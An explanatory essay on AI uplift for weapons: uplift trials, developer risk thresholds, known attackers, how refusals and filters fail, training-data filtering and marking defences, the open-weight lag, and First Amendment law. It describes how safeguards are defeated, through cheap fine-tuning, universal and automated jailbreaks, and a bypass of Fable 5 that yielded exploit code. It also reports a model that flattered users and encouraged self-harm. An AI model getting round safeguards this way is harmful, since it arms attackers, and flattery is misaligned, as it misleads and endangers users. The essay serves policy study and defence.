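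Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant (p = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far.

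Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main test proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a modest one. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to worry about, and the top of Hong's interval is about half that. A smaller increase could still matter. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a weapon and two succeed. Multiplying each person's chance of success by 1.4 would add nearly one success a year.

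Small gains might also compound. If a project had five steps and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the whole project would become more than five times as likely to succeed. But this assumes the steps are independent. For the three central tasks together, the researchers' model estimated a ratio of only 1.32, which doesn't suggest much compounding.

Beginners in the AI group couldn't always spot a wrong answer, and the models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the group without AI, but asked for the correct materials no more often. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

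The internet group's results partly support the leak position. The researchers had expected people without a mentor to struggle to grow cells, but more than half of the internet group learned to do it. People can evidently learn more practical skills from ordinary sources than experts had assumed.

The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so they couldn't test whether AI helps someone set one up. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

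### Biology on paper and on screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped people much more when the tasks involved no lab work. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult biology questions, alternating between AI and the ordinary internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer-based tasks, each with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

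Access to AI raised accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers to wrong ones).

On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. On a test of molecular biology, the experts did better than novices who used AI.

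Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for reasons in the participants' written answers. In the model's classifications, major error correction was 37 percentage points more common in answers written with AI, with a wide confidence interval of 6 to 67 points. Independent research and explanation didn't change significantly. This supports the idea that an assistant can do some of a teacher's correcting. But participants most often named explanations as the most useful help, followed by finding information, and only 12% named error detection.

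One of the tasks, a problem in virus design, suggests that AI can also help people find the right source. The researchers gave every participant the scientific paper they needed. Those without AI then scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a statistically similar result. Perhaps AI didn't help because finding the paper would have been much of the difficulty. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the question and the models sometimes refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

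Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. People could therefore get more from the same models by learning to use them well, so a trial with inexperienced users may understate how much AI will help them later.

The models in this study still had safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because participants who didn't mention a refusal may never have received one. Many difficult biology questions are harmless, and some participants had experience in testing language models.

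The two trials used many of the same models, so the difference in results is probably due in large part to the tasks. A written test requires only a correct answer, whereas in a laboratory the person must also recognise that the answer is correct and put it into practice.

### Four kinds of weapon

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found that how much an AI model adds to what people can do with the internet alone can also depend on the weapon. The study recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots. One group used only the internet, a second used an unreleased AI model, and a third planned without the model, then revised the plan with its help the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

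The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared in both new plans and revised ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this test. For chemical weapons, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not the science. It helped least with biological weapons.

Good instructions often did not lead to better plans. Experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans they assessed and in almost the same share of the radiological plans, but only the radiological plans passed the overall test. A trial that measured only the quality of a chatbot's answers would not have shown this difference.

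The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes many comparisons, so the results don't show that uplift was zero for the other three kinds of weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the correction can hide real dangers, and argue that in safety work a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The experts also had to guess how well the plans would work, since nobody could carry them out. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, so it gives little evidence about whether AI helps people design a bomb.

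Amazon employees led the study, and the company responded to the results by training the model against the requests that had caused concern and updating its filter. When the researchers tested the new version, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is some evidence that safeguards can reduce uplift, though Amazon had an interest in that result.

### What developers conclude about newer models

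The laboratory trial and the written tests mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and developers have released many stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The main public evidence on newer models is the system card, in which the developer reports its own tests.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

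In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, partly as a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but considered the uplift from the weaker Sonnet 5 to be limited, with some uncertainty.

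Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities, whereas it had only treated Mythos 5 as if it did. It still placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with "some uncertainty".

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was concerned about "novice uplift", meaning help that would let people with little scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons. According to The Decoder's summary of a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a high-risk rating in summer 2025 because of this concern and lowered it that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers.

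These judgements are harder to check than a randomised trial. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons rests mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Such exercises can miss abilities that a more skilful user would find. A developer also has reasons to rate the risk too low or too high, because a low rating makes it easier to sell a model with few restrictions and a high one protects the company from blame if something goes wrong.

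Even so, the two thresholds show a limit of the library comparison. Parts of the method for making a known weapon may be public, but no library contains the design of a weapon that nobody has invented. If a model could do the work of the rare experts who might invent one, it would give its users something they could not look up.

Trained people would probably gain more from that help than novices. They would be better at spotting a model's mistakes, which was one of the main difficulties for the novices in Hong's trial. When Anthropic explained why it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, it mentioned states that probably have active weapons programmes, and sophisticated users who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Trials with undergraduates can't measure what AI adds to a team of trained biologists.

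### What is known about attackers who used chatbots

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI knew of hundreds of users who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to Pearl, most of the requests concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges considered some of the answers "deadly accurate", and some were simple enough for a high school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it reports requests to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

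The reviewers could judge whether the answers were accurate, but not what the users would have found elsewhere or whether they intended to act on the answers. Some users may just have been curious, like most readers of *Hit Man*. The report shows that safeguards failed repeatedly in 2025, but it doesn't link those failures to an attack.

The known attacks and plots are also weak evidence of uplift. In January 2025, an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI made a version of the library argument, saying that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. He had years of military training, so he may well have managed without ChatGPT. McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill* mentions another person who built a bomb in the United States in 2026 with ChatGPT's help, but doesn't say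 how much the help mattered.

Police in India arrested a doctor accused of planning to attack crowded areas with a plant toxin. Inc. reports that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. He already had scientific training, and the arrest came before any attack, so the case can't show whether a chatbot would have made the difference. But his use of ChatGPT left the police a record, which reading a library book would not have done.

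Of these cases, Boko Haram's motorcycle attack comes closest to a successful attack that depended on technical advice. The riders still needed a lot of practice, and Pearl's point about the book is plausible, but nobody knows whether they would have thought to look for a book. An assistant that answers whatever people ask may be useful to those who would never have searched a library. Similarly, the students in Beijing rarely looked for foreign news until somebody drew their attention to it.

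In February 2026 a teenager in Canada killed eight people and wounded 25 others in a shooting. McHugh reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees had earlier suggested reporting the shooter's ChatGPT queries about gun violence to the police, but the company's leaders decided that the queries didn't meet their criteria for a report. Nothing in McHugh's account suggests that ChatGPT taught the shooter a skill she needed. A warning to the police might have mattered more than a refusal, though McHugh doubts that closer monitoring would reliably prevent such attacks.

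## Whether controls on AI assistants hold

OpenAI could ban the users who asked ChatGPT about poisons because their conversations took place on its own computers. Paladin Press couldn't know which buyers of *Hit Man* were planning a murder, and Defense Distributed couldn't withdraw the Liberator's files once other people had copied them.

A hosted model runs on a company's own machines, and customers reach it over the internet. The company can log questions, ban people, and give a vetted virologist an answer that it withholds from everyone else. It can also change the model after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in April 2025 after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A government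 can use this power too, as the United States did in its 2026 order against Anthropic.

OpenAI has no such power over gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from one website. If testers found a dangerous fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would keep working.

| | Book or file | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
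|---|---|---|---|
| Can the publisher change copies already in use? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the publisher see what each reader asks, and ban some? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the publisher answer one person and refuse another? | No | No | Yes |
| Can a reader ask it questions? | No | Yes | Yes |

An open-weight model is in one way more worrying than a book, because it can be copied like any file and can still explain things like an assistant. The biggest ones need expensive computers, but models that run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

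### How refusals, filters and monitoring fail

Training a model to refuse doesn't remove its knowledge, so clever wording can get around the refusal. With an open-weight model, people can also train the refusal away. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that even a long attack of this kind may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

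Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests to begin with. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open release. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write software attacks or break into simulated networks.

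Because a filter is separate from the model, the developer can improve it without retraining, so a trick that gets past it may stop working within days. But harmful work and ordinary research can look alike, so a filter will let some harmful work through and block some ordinary research. Users of an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

Monitoring an account over many conversations can reveal a worrying pattern in questions that seem harmless one at a time, and knowing that a company keeps records may deter some people. But it often works too late, since a user may have read the answers before the company bans the account, and a banned user can try another company's assistant. As the shooting in Canada showed, someone also has to decide which accounts to report to the police. It is hard to say how well monitoring works, because a developer can't count the dangerous accounts it misses.

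### The cost of getting past a safeguard

The best public measurement of these safeguards comes from AISI, whose experts try to defeat them. They look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In December 2025, AISI reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found one in every system it tested, which means that every system failed by the standard of containment.

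AISI found, however, that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the later of two leading systems released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours. This increase is a direct measure of friction, in the sense used for the Great Firewall or a packet of painkillers.

Needing a few hours won't stop a determined expert, but a novice might need far longer or never succeed. A novice could instead copy a technique that an expert had published. On a hosted model, however, the developer can fix the weakness that a published technique exploits, so people have to keep finding new jailbreaks. No one could do the same for the copies of *Hit Man*, and a file that has leaked once can keep being copied.

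The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, on one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that protection varied hugely between companies and between kinds of request. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's explanation that the difference is "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" goes into the defences. A successful jailbreak shows only that the model complied, and the answer may still be wrong or useless to a beginner.

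Expert hours also may not remain the right measure of how hard a safeguard is to defeat. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, the difficulty may depend more on how quickly the developer notices the attempts and blocks the account, which is possible only with a hosted model.

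### Models that never learned the dangerous material

A safeguard on an open-weight model has to withstand attempts to remove it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build one by keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, so that an attacker would have no hidden knowledge to recover.

Researchers trained several language models from scratch that differed only in how their training text was filtered. An automatic search flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

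O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on biology related to weapons, as a stand-in for truly dangerous facts. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that version, but they performed as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

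O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The training took about 17 hours on two of the most powerful chips then available, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training, and some quickly stopped working even when the new text was unrelated to biology.

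The filtered models had one large weakness. When the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer, the models used it about as well as an unfiltered model did. Another technique, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model which has to look something up probably gives little uplift, because the user could look it up too. The virus design task in the last section offers weak support for this, though finding and understanding the right paper can be much of the work. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a model ignorant of virology would search the virology literature poorly, and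 filtering would keep much of its value even when a search engine is available.

The same weakness could be useful on a hosted model. A company could offer everyone a model trained without sensitive biology and connect it to a database of that material only when a vetted researcher is using it.

Other results on filtering are mixed. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance. If guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55% (invented figures), the filtered one would score 45%, still 20 points above guessing. Casper and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss. In October 2026 AISI reported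 that filtering worked well and selectively in open-weight models of proteins, but that the effect didn't necessarily last after further training.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the developers removed. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a niche topic, presumably because a model can fill small gaps from related material. If so, an effective filter also has to remove a lot of harmless material. O'Brien's models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses. The people who built the models also tested their durability themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that a safeguard survives training on thousands of examples, but when other people attack such safeguards, the best have lasted only several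 hundred training steps.

### Marking the material instead of removing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, take nearly the opposite approach. They think a model refuses more accurately if it knows the answer it is refusing to give. During training they put a mark in front of hazardous sentences, then taught the model to give the hazardous answer when the mark is present and to refuse the same question without it. The company running the model controls the mark and never gives it to the public.

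On Lee and colleagues' main model, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the score on a mix of general subjects and ordinary biology fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training reduced hazardous accuracy to 1.9%, but the general score fell to 47.9% because the model refused so many harmless questions. When asked questions without multiple-choice options, the marked model refused 87.9% of the hazardous ones. It also refused 30.1% of the questions in an ordinary virology test, which is fewer than the 48.2% refused after plain refusal training but still enough to frustrate a virology student.

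To check their explanation, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that learned more of the hazardous material were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. The models that were better at refusing therefore also tended to have more hazardous knowledge to withhold.

Lee and colleagues assume that attackers never obtain the model's parameters. Using marking in an open-weight model would be a poor idea, since it would give everyone a model deliberately taught the dangerous answers. Anyone who stole a hosted model built this way would get the same answers. Marking therefore makes control of dangerous information depend partly on the company's computer security, whereas a successfully filtered model would give a thief much less of that information.

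### The few months that a refusal may buy

The strongest leak argument about AI is that people can wait for an open-weight model to answer what a hosted model refuses. This argument doesn't depend on anyone defeating the hosted model's safeguards. If an open-weight model will soon be able to answer the same question, a company that refuses today only delays access until then, and if a rival's hosted model already answers, the refusal doesn't delay access at all. Meanwhile, the company's lawful customers put up with mistaken refusals.

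Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most recent estimate of that lag. For each major open-weight model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model to match its score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

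The gap seems wider in computer security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates can differ even for a single model. AISI judged DeepSeek V4-Pro about five months behind on short security tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind on a broader set of tests.

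These figures could understate the interval that matters, because a model can match an older rival's average score and still lack one dangerous skill. In the July tests of Kimi K3, the most capable American models wrote attacks that took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a whole company network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released hosted models had done that in earlier testing. None of these studies measures the gap for biological weapons.

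The interval isn't fixed, either. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. One reason is tighter American control of advanced chips. Another is that companies have made it harder to train one model on the output of another, a method called distillation. The chip rules restrict a material, as the limits on cold medicine do, and they may make controls on knowledge last longer.

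### Whether defences improve in the meantime

Supporters of controls reply that a delay of a few months is worth having if somebody uses it. AISI calls this gap a preparation time, during which people who protect computer systems can use the best hosted models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

The value of that time depends on how long the defence takes. If defenders need *d* months to prepare and the interval lasts *g* months, the public is exposed for *d* − *g* months, or not at all if the defence is ready first. With a six-month interval, a defence that takes four months is ready in time, and one that takes nine leaves three months of exposure. If a vaccine takes five years, the same interval shortens the exposure only from 60 months to 54. This assumes that the hosted safeguards hold during the interval and that defenders start work at once.

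The effect of the interval also depends on the danger. New hosted models keep finding new kinds of software flaw, so defenders get a new head start with each generation. But for help with making a known weapon, the interval ends permanently once an open-weight model can guide a novice through the process. After that, a hosted assistant's refusal can still stop people who don't bother to switch, as the evidence on small hurdles suggests, but it no longer keeps the knowledge from anyone who does. Filtering could delay this if the makers of the best open-weight models all used it, but a single capable unfiltered model would end the benefit.

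There are signs that computer security defenders use the time before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI has limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing. Defenders can now fix these flaws before an open-weight model finds them.

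A flaw can still do harm after someone has fixed it, though. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, and they revealed the flaws before users had received the updates.

So the number of flaws found is weak evidence of whether the interval helps. A better test would record three dates for each flaw: when a restricted model found it, when most users had installed the fix, and when an open-weight model could first exploit it. If most users usually had the fix before an open-weight model could exploit the flaw, the interval would have prevented real attacks. If open-weight models could usually exploit the flaw before then, defenders would need faster updates more than stricter refusals. For biology, the equivalent evidence would be progress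 during the interval in screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks or making vaccines, and a few months is a short time for any of these.

Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. If he is right, releasing a tool to both sides at once favours the attacker, and even a short head start for defenders is more useful than it seems.

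### What remains to control after release

Governments have conceded part of the leak argument. China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt AI technology that developers have already released openly. Howard Rosenblum of the NSA made much the same point about the Phasorphone. The exemption means that the decision to release a model matters more than anything a government or company can do about it afterwards, though controls may still be useful for technology that remains private.

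A developer can prepare for that decision by releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group of users, and by first having its own staff try to undo the safeguards. Few developers seem to test their safeguards this way. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported such a test before release.

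## Whether the state may restrict what an AI assistant says

A company whose AI assistant refuses to answer a question doesn't violate the First Amendment, which restricts only the state. The Constitution matters when the government causes the refusal, as it could if Congress banned certain answers, an agency required a licence before foreigners could use a model, or a court made a company pay for harm that followed an answer.

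### Refusing by choice and refusing under orders

The First Amendment may protect a company's decision to have its AI assistant refuse a request. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) compares AI companies to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction. The companies choose the training text, adjust the model with human feedback and add safeguards, partly according to their own values. On this view, a law that forced a company's assistant to answer would resemble one that forced a newspaper to print an article.

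The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the state may restrict what an AI assistant says, but four justices have raised doubts about a related question. In a 2024 case on social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. She asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if the tool determines which posts are hateful. The same doubt could apply to an assistant that determines what is harmful, though it applies less to a specific rule that people wrote, such as never helping with nerve agents.

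A recent ruling protects companies that defend their restrictions in public. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement explaining why. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company.

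Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that this was unlawful retaliation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She held that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier but may not punish one for criticising it. A narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington when she ruled, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

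Lin's ruling on free speech rests on what Anthropic said in public, not on what Claude says or refuses to say. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions. He never used the Act, and Lin didn't have to decide whether doing so would have been constitutional.

Lawsuits can pressure companies into refusing too. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free speech group FIRE, starts from a 1964 Supreme Court case. An Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. Alabama argued that the First Amendment didn't apply to a dispute between private parties. The Court disagreed, because a state uses its power when its courts punish speech.

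AI developers can't check every answer in advance, the way a newspaper can check every sentence before printing it. Tone therefore predicts that developers who face broad liability will block whole subjects. A user who gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the company chose it freely or feared a lawsuit.

### Whose speech is an answer?

In 2023 Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson asked whether the First Amendment protects what generative AI produces. In the introduction to their article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, they wrote that they were "inclined to say yes". They gave some weight to the rights of the people who create the models, but more to the rights of the people who use them.

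A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users have rights as listeners. Similarly, the government couldn't ban Aristotle's works even though he is dead and has no rights, because living readers do. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, points to a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card before they could receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. American judges may therefore find even a small obstacle unconstitutional if the government imposes it.

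Users also have rights as speakers, because many use an assistant to research or draft something they will publish. Volokh compares this to filming the police in public, which several courts have protected because people can later show others what they recorded.

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that an AI's answer isn't a communication from anybody with First Amendment rights. Developers build a model that can say almost anything, including things they know nothing about or would reject, and they can't predict its answer to a new question. Salib thinks the answer therefore doesn't express the developers' thoughts, just as a child's remarks don't express her parents' thoughts. It isn't the user's speech either, since people ask questions to get something they hadn't already thought of.

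Salib would still protect an AI's answers from some government restrictions, treating them as something people listen to or as a tool they use to speak. Judges usually review restrictions on listening and tools under tests that are easier for the government to pass, such as the intermediate scrutiny applied to the DVD-unlocking code. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, wants lawmakers to have this leeway because he thinks effective safety laws must restrict dangerous outputs broadly, well before they cause a catastrophe.

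Both sides accept that the Constitution gives users some interest in hearing a chatbot's answers, and they disagree about how strong it is. The propaganda case favours Volokh, because the Court strongly protected readers without relying on any right of the foreign sender. But that case was about political argument. Scanlon defended listeners' access to reasons for acting but not to the means to act, which shows why the same right might be weaker for technical instructions. Since Volokh and his colleagues rely mainly on users' rights, their theory is stronger when an assistant discusses abortion than when it explains how to culture a virus.

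Salib's argument seems weaker for refusals than for answers. Developers can't predict most of what a model will say, but they decide which subjects it should refuse and test whether it does. A refusal may therefore express the developer's view more clearly than an answer does.

### A chemistry question and a planned poisoning

Suppose a student asks an assistant why so many explosives contain nitrogen. Under Volokh's theory, a law against answering would restrict what she may hear because of its content, so it would have to pass one of the strictest constitutional tests. Salib's theory would apply an easier test, but the law would probably fail that too, because it would block a great deal of ordinary chemistry and prevent very little crime.

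Suppose a man tells the assistant that he plans to poison his business partner and asks how to do it. A human chemist who knowingly helped him could go to prison. This is the exception that Volokh supports most confidently, because the speaker knows what this particular listener intends.

With an assistant, however, perhaps nobody at the company has read the message. Volokh thinks that if the law punished only people who meant to help criminals, the company would not be liable unless the responsible employees wanted to promote such crimes. If publishers can also be liable for knowingly distributing information that helps criminals, he thinks AI companies might be too, but he calls the whole question "difficult and unresolved".

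He thinks a company may be liable for defamation if someone tells it that its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood and it does nothing reasonable to stop this. By the same reasoning, a company might be liable for helping the poisoner if its staff saw and ignored a warning about his account. Such a rule could discourage monitoring, since a company that never looked at its users' conversations would be less likely to be liable.

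Under Salib's theory, lawmakers could forbid dangerous output, or require precautions against it, without asking what the company knew or what any employee intended.

Tone would distinguish the two requests by comparing a chatbot to a stranger. Courts rarely blame a stranger for giving general information, but they treat someone who coaches a bank robber through a particular robbery as a collaborator. Tone doubts that developers could spot such cases among so many conversations. This objection is fair when a request is vague or disguised, but weaker when the user announces the crime. A company's filters may already be screening the user's question before the model answers it.

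The two theories disagree most about requests that fall between the student's harmless one and the poisoner's plainly criminal one, such as a detailed virology question from somebody who gives no reason for asking. Under Volokh's theory, the government could probably require a refusal only by relying on his exception for extraordinarily serious harm. Under Salib's, lawmakers would have wide, though not unlimited, freedom to require one.

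### What courts have said so far

The best-known ruling on AI output concerned a companion chatbot, not technical instructions. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged he had become addicted to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds.

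On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", which is narrower than ruling that AI output isn't speech. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, and Conway could have returned to the question once there was evidence. The Free Speech Center reports that she also found the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". She allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it.

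Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question for Judge Conway was whose speech they were. He suspects that the defendants avoided that question on purpose. Relying on their users' right to listen left them free to deny, in a future defamation case, that they had published anything. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objected that Conway had ignored the developers' own right to speak. The parties later settled, so no higher court decided who was right.

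The cases against OpenAI haven't settled the question either. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) reported in July that a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT aided a mass shooting at a university was still at an early stage. In August, Tone cited a tracker that had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. One plaintiff, a pastor in Florida, blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung.

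The shooting case may be more relevant than *Garcia* to the question of help with crimes. The plaintiffs will have to deal with a decision in which the Supreme Court rejected claims against Twitter by families of terrorism victims, on the grounds that failing to stop terrorists from using a service isn't the same as aiding them. But a judge could see ChatGPT as more actively involved than Twitter, because it composes its own answers, while Twitter only carried what terrorists wrote.

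Courts abroad don't have to apply the First Amendment. Navaroli reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false information in an AI-written summary of search results. The judges reasoned that the text came from an algorithm and didn't express anyone's beliefs.

### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department used export law to impose the US government's most drastic restriction on an AI assistant so far. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

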